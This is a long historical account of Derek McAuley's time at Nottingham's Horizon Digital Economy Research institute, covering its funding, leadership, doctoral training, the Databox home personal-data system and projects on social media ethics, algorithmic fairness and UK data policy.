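# Derek McAuley and Horizon Digital Economy Research at Nottingham, 2009–2025

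## What Horizon was and what McAuley directed

Horizon Digital Economy Research was a publicly funded research institute at the University of Nottingham in England. Between 2009 and December 2025, its members studied the data that people leave behind when they use phones, websites and household devices, and how businesses and public services could use those data while leaving people some control over them. The computer scientist Derek McAuley directed Horizon for much of that time and retired from the post in January 2024.

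McAuley's own work needs to be distinguished from Horizon's as a whole. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *A Celebration of 15 Years* (2025) counts 1,524 publications by the institute's members over fifteen years. McAuley's personal website lists well under a hundred from the Nottingham years. The institute is also easily confused with the doctoral school of the same name, which other people ran.

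### From networks to personal data

McAuley worked on networks and operating systems before he turned to personal data. His Cambridge PhD, published in 1990, was on protocols for high-speed networks. As a lecturer in Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, he worked with Ian Leslie on Fairisle, a local network that carried all its traffic in small cells of fixed size. With Mark Hayter, he worked on the Desk Area Network, which applied the same idea inside a workstation, so that the camera, screen and processor exchanged cells through a switch instead of sharing one internal channel. He then worked on operating systems for audio and video, where the hard part is dividing a machine fairly among programs that need it at the same time. In a later paper, Rolf Neugebauer and McAuley treated electrical energy as another resource for the operating system to meter and price. Tracking what each program uses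 resembles the problem Horizon's engineers later faced with apps that requested a household's data.

McAuley moved from Cambridge to a chair at Glasgow, then returned in July 1997 to help found Microsoft's Cambridge research laboratory. In July 2002 he founded a small Intel laboratory there. Intel closed it while he was spending a year with the company in Oregon. He was then involved in two start-ups, XenSource, which made software for running several operating systems on one machine, and Netronome, which worked on network processing. He joined Nottingham in 2009.

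### The digital economy programme and its three awards

That year Research Councils UK (RCUK), then the joint body of the country's public research funders, set up large centres for what it called the digital economy. The science minister, Lord Drayson, announced three "hubs", at Aberdeen, Nottingham and Newcastle. The University of Aberdeen's *New research centres to transform the way we live in Digital Britain* described them as the councils' biggest investment yet in a digital Britain. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) led the programme and made the hub grants. According to UKRI's *Area of investment and support*, the theme also brought together work by the arts and social science councils and the innovation agency Innovate UK.

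Aberdeen's hub focused on rural communities. Nottingham's began with the creative industries and transport, according to an announcement that July by one of its partners, the artists' group Blast Theory (2009). The University of Exeter, which had a small share in the project, said the aim was to find new uses for the electronic "footprints" people leave when they use mobile and internet services. It said there were 36 partners, including the BBC, Network Rail and the theme park Alton Towers.

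EPSRC went on to fund Horizon three times. The dates and sums are those Horizon Digital Economy Research gave in 2025.

| Award | Dates | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy Hub | 1 October 2009 to 30 September 2015 | £12,610,085 |
| From Human Data to Personal Experience | 1 August 2015 to 31 July 2020 | £4,062,954 |
| Trusted Data Driven Products | 8 December 2020 to 7 December 2025 | £4,075,505 |

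The three awards total about £20.7 million, and the first was roughly three times the size of either successor. After 2015, Horizon had a much smaller core grant, and its members relied on money they won project by project. Koleva says in *About us* that the three awards and work in larger national programmes kept the institute funded until December 2025.

The subject changed with each award. One project under the first was ArtMaps, which linked artworks in the Tate's collection to places on a map and invited the public to discuss the links. The second award focused on experiences built on data about people, and on collecting those data more openly. The third was about products with a physical and a digital part, such as a snack bowl containing a simple game that regulated whose turn it was to eat. This award was motivated by what Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Horizon Trusted Data-Driven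 Products* calls a "growing crisis of trust" over the commercial use of personal data.

Descriptions of Horizon often give a figure of £40 million. This comes from McAuley, who described it in *About us* as the initial investment by RCUK, the university and more than 100 academic and industrial partners in the hub and the doctoral centre together. It was not a grant; Horizon's *Completed Research Grants* lists the founding hub award at £12.58 million and the first doctoral award at £5.7 million, a total of £18.3 million. Most of the remaining £21.7 million would have had to come from the university and the partners, and McAuley did not say how much was cash rather than staff time, equipment or access.

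### Directors and co-directors

McAuley was the institute's public face when the second award came in July 2015. In the University of Nottingham's *University shares £23m investment in 'Digital Britain'* (2015), he appears as "Horizon Director" and sets out the plans. But the same announcement lists four professors as leading the centre: Steve Benford, McAuley and Tom Rodden from computer science, and Sarah Sharples from engineering.

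It is harder to establish when McAuley first became director. Horizon's list of completed grants does not name investigators, so it does not show who was principal investigator, the researcher who answers to the funder for a grant, in 2009. Horizon later congratulated Rodden as "our founding member", which suggests that McAuley did not found it alone. It is also unclear who ran Horizon in 2013–14, when McAuley spent a year as chief innovation officer of the Digital Catapult, a new national centre for getting digital research into business. His account of that year does not mention who was in charge of Horizon. He was still involved with it to some extent, since at a workshop in Bangalore in February 2014 he gave one talk introducing the Catapult and another on Horizon's research. "Director from 2009 to 2024" is an acceptable summary, but the evidence does not confirm that he held the post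 in every one of those years.

From 2020, Koleva's and McAuley's titles overlap. Horizon announced the third award with a statement from Boriana Koleva, "who will direct Horizon", and the University of Edinburgh's *Next Generation Digital Economy Centre* lists Koleva first, with 22 co-investigators. In a foreword to Horizon Digital Economy Research's 2021 brochure, *Impact Highlights*, McAuley welcomed "our new Director Professor Boriana Koleva"; the brochure also describes McAuley as "Our Co-Director". In evidence to a parliamentary committee in June 2022, Horizon Digital Economy Research (2022) called McAuley "Director of Horizon". Horizon Digital Economy Research's slide deck *Trusted Data-Driven Products* lists both under "Directors".

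Koleva seems to have held the third grant and run its programme, while McAuley seems to have kept a share in directing the institute as a whole until he retired. Koleva's phrase in 2025, "Director of Horizon's third programme", supports this. But this is an inference from job titles, which people use loosely in brochures.

### The doctoral centre

McAuley described Horizon as a hub and a Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) together, but he did not direct the CDT. The CDT's *Creating Our Lives in Data* (2021) names Benford as its director, while *Broadening horizons in the Digital Economy* (Cano, 2019) names Benford and Sharples jointly. The best indication for the early years is *The Contribution of Doctoral Skills within the Digital Economy* (Black and Brown, 2019), which lists Sharples among the directors involved in leading such centres since 2009.

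A CDT is one of EPSRC's main ways of paying for PhDs. Students arrive in yearly cohorts, receive four years' funding and take courses together alongside their own research. Nottingham's first theme was narrow. *University of Nottingham Doctoral Training Centre Studentships* (Anand, January 2009) advertised places in "location-aware ubiquitous computing", meaning computing spread through everyday objects that takes account of where they are. EPSRC renewed the centre in 2014 under the theme "My Life in Data" and in 2019 under "Creating Our Lives in Data". Benford led the 2019 award, which was to train 65 people, according to Horizon Centre for Doctoral Training's *£45m to train the next generation of global problem solvers* (2019).

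Horizon's PhD students spent their first year working out a topic with an outside partner and supervisors from more than one discipline. This was unusual in Britain, where a PhD student often starts with a topic and a single supervisor. They took 180 credits of modules, including 20 for a three-month placement, usually with the partner. By 2022 the modules included one on responsible research and innovation, which means anticipating a project's effects and changing the work in response. In a five-day design exercise, which one cohort did for Unilever, students set out the problem, sketched solutions, chose one, built a rough prototype and tried it on users.

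Some of the topics had little to do with location-aware computing. Ana Rita Pena, who started in 2019, studied automated loan decisions that use differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated noise to calculations so that the results reveal very little about any one person. The noise can reduce accuracy more for some groups of applicants than for others, and Pena wanted to know how that affects lending before firms adopt the technique.

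Two graduates took this mixture of law, ethics and computing into senior posts. Ewa Luger completed a PhD in 2014, was the first of the centre's students to become a professor, and now works on AI and data ethics at the University of Edinburgh. Luger co-directs Bridging Responsible AI Divides there, a programme with £15.9 million from the Arts and Humanities Research Council. Lachlan Urquhart finished in 2017 and stayed at Horizon as a research fellow, making card decks that present legal and ethical principles in a form designers can use. Urquhart is now an associate professor of technology law and human-computer interaction, also at Edinburgh. Urquhart worked directly with McAuley, and they wrote several papers together on law and connected devices. The sources connect Luger's career to the CDT, which is not enough to credit it to McAuley.

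In its 2025 brochure, Horizon overstates the CDT's output by crediting it with the graduation of "over 190 students". By autumn 2019 the CDT had recruited just over 120 people, of whom 50 had passed the viva, the oral examination for a PhD. The CDT's *Creating Our Lives in Data* (2022) reports that over 160 had been recruited and 83 had passed by that summer. For 190 to have graduated by October 2025, everyone recruited by summer 2022 would have had to finish, and about thirty later starters would have had to complete a four-year programme in three years or less. The brochure's figure probably includes current students. On its website, the CDT counts "over 190 PhD students", including 100 alumni and around 55 people still studying or submitting, and adds that some others left with a lesser award. Without the 55, at most about 135 people can have graduated with any award, and the number of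 doctorates was nearer 100.

### The lifelong contextual footprint

The idea of a "lifelong contextual footprint" unified the institute's early work. McAuley (2014) explained the term word by word in *Digital Economy Research*, a set of slides for an audience in Bangalore. The "footprint" is the digital traces people create "explicitly and implicitly" at home, at work and at leisure. A posted photograph is an explicit trace, and a phone's record of the masts it has connected to is an implicit one. "Contextual" means that personal technologies can infer from those traces what someone is doing and offer a suitable service. "Lifelong" means that society has to consider how to handle the traces throughout a person's life, "literally from cradle to grave".

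The first two words describe what technology does. The third adds an obligation, which creates difficulties. Horizon kept these definitions on its research page for the rest of its existence, so they were the institute's position as much as McAuley's.

A commuter's phone might record where she is. Its software can work out from the time and her direction that she is heading for the station, find that her train is late and suggest a bus. This needs only a few weeks of past journeys. But if the company behind the software keeps the records for ten years, they might also include a visit to a hospital's cancer clinic, then another every three weeks, then a run of weekdays at home. She has not told the company that she is ill, but anyone with access to the records could work it out. She agreed to the collection to get help with train times, years before she had an illness to keep private.

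Deleting everything each night would protect her, but the software could no longer learn her route, and a researcher looking for early signs of disease would have nothing to study. Elizabeth Dolan, for example, a student who joined the Horizon CDT in 2019, set out to test whether shopping records could help predict ovarian cancer and respiratory disease. She also asked whether people would be willing to donate such records for health research.

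In *Keeping it personal*, a conference talk, McAuley (2011) used electricity as his example. He noted that people saw compulsory smart meters as an invasion of privacy, although smart metering "was supposed to empower the citizen", and blamed poor security and central services. He had looked at the network traffic of one energy-monitoring system and found 287 unencrypted packets carrying a temperature and a power reading. Someone who intercepts enough of these readings can tell when a house is empty. The 2014 slides nevertheless describe "value in converting private to public" by aggregating and anonymising records, as the census has done for two centuries.

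By 2015 McAuley was calling for a move away from analysing "big data" in central stores, towards interpreting "human data" privately and ethically, citing phones and wearable devices as examples. For a commuter, that could mean software on her own device predicting a late train while the ten-year record of her movements stays with her. Horizon's researchers and their partners tried to build a device for the home on that principle, called the Databox.

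## The Databox and control over personal data, 2010–2022

The Databox grew out of an earlier design that left people's data with the companies that had collected it. McAuley co-wrote both designs, and the idea changed a good deal between them.

### Personal Containers and dataware

In October 2010 Richard Mortier, Chris Greenhalgh and McAuley presented *Personal Containers* at a workshop in Nottingham, with Alexa Spence, Anil Madhavapeddy, Jon Crowcroft and Steven Hand as co-authors. A personal container was mainly meant to control access to a person's data. Under the paper's proposal, companies would apply to the container for permission to run a particular piece of processing on the data, while the organisations that had collected the data went on storing them. Horizon hoped this would create a market that benefited both sides.

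Three months later, McAuley, Mortier and Goulding set out a technical design for such a checkpoint in *The Dataware Manifesto* (2011). They first considered making companies hand over all the data and keep no copy. They thought this would restore control but work badly. Some organisations are legally required to keep financial records, and retailers might no longer get enough out of loyalty cards to pay for collecting the data. The owner would also have to store all the data somewhere, and a machine at home needs maintenance and backups.

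Under their alternative, each person has a software catalogue of their accounts and the permissions granted on them. A company that wants to use the data submits an application in parts. Each part names a data source, such as a supermarket, and contains the code to run there, a schedule and a destination for the result. If the owner agrees, the catalogue signs each part with a secret it shares with the source. The source checks the signature before it runs the code and sends the result, and refuses to run code that the company altered after it was signed. The catalogue keeps a log, and the owner gets a regular report, perhaps monthly, of who computed what.

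One of their examples was a card payment in Tokyo. The card company could ask the owner's software "Is Derek in Tokyo?" and get a yes or no. If he is there, the payment has already revealed his location. If he is not, the company learns that the payment is probably fraudulent and little else.

The manifesto's contribution was to attach permission to a single computation instead of to a copy of the data. But the scheme relied on the data source. A supermarket, for example, would have to run other firms' code on its own machines and log it honestly. The team had a prototype catalogue and an adapter that let Facebook act as a source. They were still building the first source designed for the system and were signing applications by hand.

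### Human-data interaction

The next step was mainly a research agenda called human-data interaction, the study of how people can understand, control and negotiate the use of data about them. According to *Setting an Agenda* (2013), a post by the Human-Data Interaction research group, the subject stemmed from a discussion between Mortier and Hamed Haddadi, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London. McAuley was therefore an early co-author and not the originator.

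He and Crowcroft joined the other two that June in writing a short report, *Human-data interaction* (Haddadi, Mortier and colleagues, 2013), which distinguished the subject from human-computer interaction. The latter mostly concerns people who know they are using a machine, whereas someone whose shopping records feed a credit rating may never see the system. They called for more openness about the algorithms and more control over the conclusions the algorithms reach. They also conceded that companies treat the algorithms as trade secrets, and that ordinary people have little reason to take an interest because most of the effects are too small to notice.

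With Tristan Henderson of the University of St Andrews, the same four then organised the subject around three aims. Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues (2014), in *Human-Data Interaction*, defined them as follows:

- **Legibility** means that people can understand the data about them and what others infer from those data. Openness alone does not achieve this. A file of electricity readings is open to its owner, but a chart marking the hours when the house looks empty is legible.
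- **Agency** means that people can act on what they learn, by opting in or out, for instance, or by correcting a record or a mistaken inference.
- **Negotiability** means that the terms can change, because people change their minds, laws differ between countries, and much data concerns more than one person.

The manifesto covered permission and reporting. The later work also covered inferences, which may do more harm than the records they are drawn from, and the other people whom the data describe.

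### From the network to the home

The name "Databox" appeared in January 2015 in *Personal Data*, a paper by Haddadi, Howard and four colleagues. They proposed a networked service, at least partly a physical device, that the individual would control directly. McAuley was not an author of that paper, but he was the seventh author of a revised version that appeared at a conference in Aarhus that August.

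In *Personal Data*, the Aarhus version, Chaudhry, Crowcroft and colleagues imagined the Databox as something like an enhanced broadband router. Data could still sit in many places, but the Databox would hold the index to them and the owner would hold the keys. A device in the home would need some of the maintenance that the manifesto had wanted to avoid, but the owner could unplug it. Users of a cloud service, by contrast, have to trust the service, the firms whose machines it runs on and the local police.

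Permission also becomes much easier to withdraw. Once a company has a copy of someone's records, withdrawing permission depends on the company's cooperation. If it has only run a program on the owner's machine, the owner can stop the program, though the company keeps any results it has already received.

### What happens to a meter reading

*Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things* (2018), by McAuley's Nottingham colleagues Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree, gives the most detailed account of the later Databox design. It describes a small networked computer that collects data from household devices and online accounts. A household looking for a cheaper electricity tariff could, for example, connect its smart meter to the Databox.

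A driver, a small connecting program, writes the meter's readings into their own data store. The thermostat and the door sensor have separate stores. Each store runs in an isolated software container and encrypts its contents, so an attacker who gets into one still has to break into the others.

The household then picks a tariff-comparison app from an app store. Every app must have a manifest that sets out in layers what it will do: a short description of its purpose, the details that data protection law requires, and the full legal terms. The short layer also lists the data sources the app would use. Where there is a choice, the owner can select among them and set how often the app collects data and how often it reports. Each app also has a risk rating, which is worse for apps that send data out of the home, especially outside the EU, and for apps that can operate essential equipment such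 as the heating.

When the owner accepts, the Databox turns these choices into rules that software can enforce. A component called the arbiter issues access tokens according to these rules. The tariff app receives a token for the meter's data store but not for the door sensor's, so it cannot read the door sensor's data even if its developer wants it to.

The app adds up the 43,200 readings on the device and gets, say, 198 kilowatt-hours. The owner can look at this total before the app exports it. The comparison company receives that one number and multiplies it by each supplier's price. A tariff with a cheap night rate would need two totals. The stores log every query and export, and the owner can stop the app at any time.

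Suppose the app instead exports a total for each day. These 30 numbers can reveal when the family is away, even though they look harmless compared with 43,200. The household uses 8 kilowatt-hours on an ordinary day, but only 2 on days 11 to 17 while the family is away, roughly what the fridge and a few devices on standby need. The monthly total of 198 doesn't show this, because a household using 6.6 every day would have the same total. If the app sends each daily total at midnight, the company can tell that the house is empty while the family is still away.

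Exports from separate apps can reveal more when combined. One app might report that a household used 80 kilowatt-hours in the first ten days of a month, and another that it used 94 in the first seventeen. A developer who runs both can work out that the household used 14 in the last seven of those days. Urquhart and colleagues acknowledged that one developer could build a profile from several apps in this way. They suggested another app that would monitor the rest and warn the owner about what the combined results could disclose. That would help with apps on the same box, but it could not account for what a company already knows from other sources.

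Chaudhry and colleagues mentioned differential privacy, but the noise it adds suits statistics about many homes. For a single home, enough noise to hide a fall from 8 to 2 would make each daily figure nearly useless. They also suggested releasing only totals that nobody can break down. The monthly figure is one such total, and releasing only that seems the better protection where the purpose allows it.

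Urquhart and colleagues illustrated their design with an app that obtains a home insurance quote. The app uses electricity readings to estimate the probability that the house is occupied at each time of day, combines this with location, alarm and door-sensor data, and sends a score to a third party. The raw readings stay at home, but the app has still inferred when the house is likely to be empty, which may affect the family's premium.

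### Showing what the system did

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires data controllers, the people or organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, to follow its principles and be able to show that they have. The Databox addressed the second requirement with its manifest, which records what the owner agreed to, and its log, which records what happened. If the manifest allows one export a month and the log shows thirty, the owner has evidence of a breach.

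Apps made with the team's development kit also had an inspection screen, where the owner could follow the data through each stage of a calculation. For the insurance app, the screen would show how readings were turned into occupancy figures and how those figures were used in the score. This comes closer to legibility than a list of accesses does. Urquhart and colleagues called it a "nascent first step".

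The Databox researchers also acknowledged its limits. Many household devices send their data to the manufacturer first, on the manufacturer's terms, and the Databox can only fetch a copy afterwards. No software can make developers describe their apps in plain language. Users might need an expert to spot a breach in the log, and once data has left the house, they cannot tell from the log whether the company that received it has sold it.

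In *Realising the Right to Data Portability for the Domestic Internet of Things*, Urquhart, Sailaja and McAuley (2018) examined the GDPR right to obtain personal data from a company in a machine-readable form and move them to another. Following European regulators' guidance, they read it as covering details that a person enters and data that a device observes, such as smart meter readings, but not what the company infers. The owner of a learning thermostat could therefore ask for the movements it had detected, but not for the heating schedule it had worked out from them. The right also applies only where the company relies on consent or a contract to process the data. They saw personal information management systems, such as the Databox, as a place where people could store the data they recovered and control who used them.

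### What the team built

The software went well beyond the 2011 prototype. By 2018 the Nottingham group had described a dashboard for managing data and permissions, an app store, and a development kit in which programmers built apps by connecting ready-made blocks. The kit calculated a risk rating from the blocks while the programmer worked. McAuley was the last of sixteen authors on another paper about the system that year, led by Andy Crabtree.

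There is good evidence that the team could build the parts of the Databox, but much less evidence of its use. Urquhart and colleagues gave no results from household trials, and the sources do not show how many homes ever ran a Databox or what became of the software. Only a long trial could have shown whether families would read the manifests, keep the box running and trust it.

### Why companies might refuse

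Companies have good reasons to hold data centrally. A firm with readings from millions of households can look for patterns, train software and develop new products, and one monthly total from each home is a poor substitute. Chaudhry and colleagues accepted that a system which ignored advertisers' interests would fail. They proposed that people who withheld their data could pay money for services instead. They also argued that companies would avoid the legal expense of looking after personal data, much as online shops do by leaving card details to PayPal.

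The comparison with PayPal is not very convincing, because a shop makes no money from card numbers and is glad to be rid of them, whereas an advertising company makes its money from the records.

*Valorising the IoT Databox* (Perera, Wakenshaw and colleagues, 2016), which McAuley co-wrote, made a better commercial argument. A person can combine data from several companies, which none of those companies could do alone, and let a firm query the combined data. Owners might let firms use more data than they would release. For example, a household could give an energy company access to its smart plug data in return for a timetable for running the washing machine more cheaply.

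But the same paper identified a circular problem. Companies will not return data until people have somewhere to keep them, and people will not buy the equipment until companies return the data. The value of the data may be too low to solve this problem. Perera and colleagues cited a study in which people valued their browsing history at about €7, which would hardly pay for the equipment.

### The work of consenting

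A manifest with settings for every source gives the owner more control than a privacy policy, but it also takes more work. One of the researchers behind the January 2015 paper had tried to gather his or her own digital records. The incomplete result was over 55 gigabytes, went back more than ten years and included messages from at least six services. Although they were specialists, Haddadi and colleagues called the job "infinitely fiddly".

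Mortier and colleagues replied that agency does not oblige everyone to manage their data all the time. Enthusiasts may, while others will look only when something worries them. The manifesto had already suggested standing instructions, such as accepting every application from the tax authority. This is sensible, but most decisions would then depend on default settings and risk ratings, which somebody has to write. Urquhart and colleagues described their own ratings as "by no means infallible".

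Some evidence suggests that people want this choice. Mortier and colleagues cited a survey of 1,464 British consumers in which 94% thought they should be able to control the information collected about them, and 65% said they would share more data if organisations were open about how they used it and let them withdraw permission. But these are questionnaire answers, and agreeing that one should have control takes less effort than going through manifests.

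### Other people in the house

Because a meter records a whole household rather than one person, the Databox had separate user accounts, shared data sources and an option to require everyone's agreement before anyone deleted shared data. McAuley later co-wrote two papers on problems that such features might not solve.

The earlier paper, *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?* by Jiahong Chen, Lilian Edwards, Lachlan Urquhart and McAuley (2020), raised the possibility that householders may become joint data controllers. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which would normally cover a family looking at its own electricity use. But a landlady might install an app, choose the sensors it reads and let it send results about her lodgers to an insurer. She would then be a controller, because she helped to decide why and how the lodgers' data is processed. She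 could share legal duties with the insurer without having its lawyers to help her. This is particularly awkward for the Databox, because giving owners more real control strengthens the case for holding them responsible.

In *Putting the Right P in PIMS* (2022), Stanislaw Piasecki, Chen and McAuley warned that personal information management systems may fail to protect vulnerable people's data. A person with dementia may be unable to judge a manifest. A violent husband who runs the household's box could use the door sensor and heating data to follow his wife's movements, and keeping those data away from companies would not protect her from him. Separate accounts would help only if she were free to insist on having her own.

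Designers often assume this problem does not exist. Marillonnet, Laurent and Ates (2021), in *Personal information self-management*, assessed about a dozen systems for sharing documents with public services, for instance to renew a passport or enrol a child in school. They checked for features much like the Databox's, including consent, revocation and a history of transfers. Their security model assumes that users are trustworthy and that private companies need to be restrained.

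In 2025 and 2026 personal data stores were still specialist products, and devices like the Databox were not common in homes. Since 12 September 2025 the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products the right to obtain the data those products generate and to have it passed to another company. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to set up data-sharing schemes for individual sectors. Neither law requires companies to process data in the home.

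## Research on algorithms and advice to government, 2014–2022

The Databox could keep raw data in the home, but a decision based on those data, such as an insurance score calculated there, could still be wrong or discriminatory. From about 2014, alongside their work on the Databox, Horizon's researchers studied how algorithms use data about people, including to choose which news, adverts and search results each person sees. The research ran through three linked projects, CaSMa, UnBias and ReEnTrust. McAuley led CaSMa and probably UnBias. The University of Oxford led ReEnTrust, in which he had little visible part.

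### CaSMa and consent on social media

The Citizen-centric Approaches to Social Media Analysis (CaSMa) project ran for about two years until early 2016, with more than £400,000 from the Economic and Social Research Council. The University of Nottingham's press release *Protecting our rights to privacy and digital dignity* lists McAuley as principal investigator.

The project examined how researchers could ethically study posts by people who had never agreed to be in a study. Facebook had recently altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether this affected their emotions. Its terms and conditions mentioned research, but it did not ask those users for permission. Elvira Perez Vallejos, a senior research fellow at Horizon, objected that the users might have included children and people with poor mental health.

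Her colleague Ansgar Koene surveyed people about the kinds of research they would allow. Chris Carter asked academics how they reviewed the ethics of social media studies, and Ramona Statache compared what the public, industry and government meant by privacy. McAuley argued for consent on practical grounds, because people were increasingly posting in private and researchers would soon need users' informed cooperation to see most of the material.

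According to UKRI's grant record, *CaSMa*, the team concluded that people often underestimate the risks of personal data and that there are too few safeguards. These conclusions are broad, and the team reported them while its consent survey was still running. The team had also promised tools and data repositories for social scientists. The project's list of outputs includes six journal papers, 37 workshops and 102 blog posts, but no such tool. The team's contribution to new ethics guidelines for the British Association for Applied Linguistics was a more definite result.

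### UnBias and the problem of fairness

UnBias, which CaSMa (2017) called its "spiritual successor", ran from September 2016 to December 2018 with EPSRC funding. Nottingham led it, with Oxford and Edinburgh as partners, according to the University of Oxford's *UnBias*. The project's staff page listed Koene and Perez Vallejos as co-investigators and McAuley only as a professor and director of Horizon. He was probably the principal investigator, since he was the most senior member of the lead university's team, but Koene and Perez Vallejos seem to have run much of the work.

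The researchers studied whether the algorithms that personalise online services treat users fairly, and how to make them fairer. In one study, they gave participants a scenario with a scarce resource and five algorithms for sharing it out. UnBias (2018) reported that participants understood the algorithms but disagreed on which were best and worst. Some wanted roughly equal shares, some wanted to make as many people as possible happy, and others wanted to reward merit. If a council had ten laptops for two schools, the first group might give five to each, while the second might give all ten to the larger school.

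Participants also changed their choices when the researchers changed the scenario slightly, and found it much easier to say what was unfair than what was fair. This is a problem for any developer who hopes to use one definition of fairness everywhere. Oxford's team, which watched people browsing, reported that users apply their own judgement to what an algorithm shows them, so its effect on their opinions or behaviour is hard to trace.

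### The youth juries

Nottingham's main contribution was a series of "youth juries", group discussions in which teenagers considered problems of life online and proposed remedies. The team had developed the method in CaSMa. *A comparison of presentation methods for conducting youth juries* gives the clearest account of the format, based on 16 sessions of about two hours, each with roughly twelve young people.

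The participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about the devices and services they used, what they knew about removing content and staying safe, who they thought regulated the digital world and how much say they felt they had in it. Then they sat in a horseshoe and watched a series of short scenes, performed by actors or shown on a screen. After each scene they discussed the issues it raised and suggested what should change. They completed another survey at the end.

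UnBias applied the youth jury method to algorithms, mostly with 13- to 17-year-olds. *UnBias Youth Juries*, by Dowthwaite, Creswick and colleagues, reports that the project held its first juries in February 2017 and that feedback from them led the team to consider adding interactive tasks.

Many jurors found personalisation convenient but crude. One complained that Netflix recommended films with the same actor, when the film itself had mattered. Some were happy for an algorithm to choose music but worried that it might hide important news. Helen Creswick and colleagues at Horizon found that many jurors felt resigned about terms and conditions, which they had to accept to use a service.

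In the surveys, 84.3% wanted more control over their personal data online and 65.6% wanted more influence over how digital services are run. During the sessions, 93.8% came up with some idea for improving the internet for young people. UnBias also reported that participants felt they could not control what happened to their data, but only 40.7% agreed. Another 11.9% came under the unclear heading "neutral agree", and the remaining 47.4% did not agree.

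The project's summary gives one figure for each question and does not compare answers from the start and end of a session, so it does not show whether the juries changed anyone's mind. A before-and-after comparison would help, but it would need a similar group who answered both surveys without joining a jury, because participants might answer differently the second time just from having seen the questions or guessed what the organisers hoped to hear. A survey on the same afternoon also cannot show whether a new opinion lasts or affects what someone does online.

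The researchers chose the scenes, and scenes about problems tend to prompt worries. The juries were therefore a good way to learn what teenagers object to and what remedies they can think of, but a poor way to estimate how many British teenagers share those views.

### ReEnTrust and trust in algorithms

The ReEnTrust project, which ran from December 2018 to May 2021, studied what would restore people's trust in an algorithm after it had failed them. EPSRC gave it almost £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Online tool to help establish trust in AI*. Horizon's *Peeling back the surface* names five Nottingham researchers, including Koene and Perez Vallejos but not McAuley.

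Edinburgh's researchers set out to build a website where users could criticise an algorithm and discuss it with the company responsible, while AI software suggested compromises. The plan, described in the University of Oxford's *ReEnTrust*, also included a "trust index" for comparing platforms. Researchers at Nottingham and Oxford studied the users, holding three-hour workshops with people aged 16 to 25 and people over 65. *A call to action*, by Portillo, Dowthwaite and colleagues, reported on discussions with 13- to 17-year-olds about their experiences of algorithms.

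The ReEnTrust team concluded that older and younger people may need different things before they trust an algorithm, and that companies should fit their explanations to the audience. Its policy brief, *Rebuilding and enhancing trust in algorithms*, called for a regulator or an accredited third party to certify algorithms that significantly affect people or society. Certification is the most useful of these recommendations because an inspector would have to examine the algorithm itself. A good explanation might persuade people to trust a hotel ranking that still favours whichever hotel pays the most commission.

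### From the juries to the children's code

Perez Vallejos and colleagues ran CaSMa's 18 juries with iRights (later 5Rights), a campaign founded by the film-maker and peer Baroness Kidron. *Announcement* (Perez Vallejos, 2017) publicised the launch in Parliament, in January 2017, of a report on the juries. In March, the House of Lords Communications Committee published *Growing up with the internet*, the report of its inquiry into children and the internet. McAuley had given oral evidence to the inquiry, adding to a written submission by Perez Vallejos and others. This work came out of CaSMa, since UnBias had held its first juries only in February.

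Horizon Digital Economy Research counts seven citations of its research in the Lords report. The citations show that the committee used the work, but the committee may not have found it independently, because its specialist adviser, Marina Jirotka, was an Oxford professor on the UnBias team.

Kidron then persuaded Parliament to add protection for children to the Data Protection Act 2018. Section 123 of the Act, which Horizon calls "amendment 123", requires the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, to produce an Age Appropriate Design Code. The code came into force in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt. Its 15 standards include high privacy settings by default and explanations that children can understand. Companies must also switch off profiling by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, so the code covers what algorithms do with data as well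 as how data are stored.

The code covers online services that children are likely to use. Breaking it is not in itself an offence, but the Commissioner and the courts must take it into account when they apply data protection law. Horizon's brochure therefore exaggerates when it says that the code "became UK law" and that any organisation providing an online service had to change. Horizon had an indirect influence, giving evidence to the Lords and, with 5Rights, to the Commissioner, while Kidron's campaign won the change in the law.

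### The standard on algorithmic bias

Koene also chaired a working group on algorithmic bias at the IEEE, an international engineering association that publishes technical standards. The group's draft was known as P7003, and the IEEE published the finished standard as IEEE 7003-2024 in January 2025, six years after UnBias ended. It sets out how developers can look for unwanted bias, record what they find and keep checking after a system is in use. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

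Koene and other UnBias researchers had more ambitious plans for public bodies. They were preparing to recommend, in a report for the European Parliament, compulsory "algorithmic impact assessments" whenever a public authority buys or uses an algorithmic system. The authority would have to publish the system's purpose, scope and intended use. The researchers also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and technical help for journalists investigating algorithms. McAuley did not co-write the report.

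### McAuley's advice on automated decisions

In 2016 McAuley, Lilian Edwards and Laurence Diver proposed widening privacy impact assessment into "social impact assessment". In a privacy impact assessment, an organisation lists the personal data a project will use, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how to reduce the risk. The three thought that existing guidance on privacy in design was too abstract for engineers, and that companies often applied it after they had made the important decisions. They wanted companies to consider wider social effects as soon as they had an idea for a product. A privacy assessment of a smart thermostat might cover who can see the temperature readings, while a social assessment might also cover whether a landlord could use the thermostat to turn down a tenant's heating.

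Horizon's researchers gave evidence in 2014 to the Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into social media data. In its report that November, *Responsible Use of Data*, the committee criticised long and complex terms and conditions and asked the government to develop a standard for companies to explain how they use personal data.

Between 2019 and 2022 McAuley put his name to at least fifteen submissions to Parliament, government and regulators, according to the University of Nottingham's repository. The submissions show positions he endorsed, but he did not necessarily write them. Horizon Digital Economy Research credits the legal scholar Anna-Maria Piskopani with preparing three: the November 2021 response on data protection reform, the January 2022 evidence on the right to privacy and the June 2022 evidence on connected technology.

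In *Response to Call for Evidence* (2022), McAuley, Crabtree and colleagues told the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that profiling can reinforce stereotypes, often without people knowing it is happening, and that people can lose access to public services because of wrong predictions. They suggested human rights impact assessments for cameras and facial recognition in public places.

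They placed most of the responsibility on companies, which should build privacy and security into products from the start, with large firms taking the lead. Security labels could help buyers hold manufacturers to account. In the home, however, they wanted clearer rules on how vendors and householders share legal duties, because vendors have much more power. They did not propose a new rule on who should compensate a person harmed by an automated decision.

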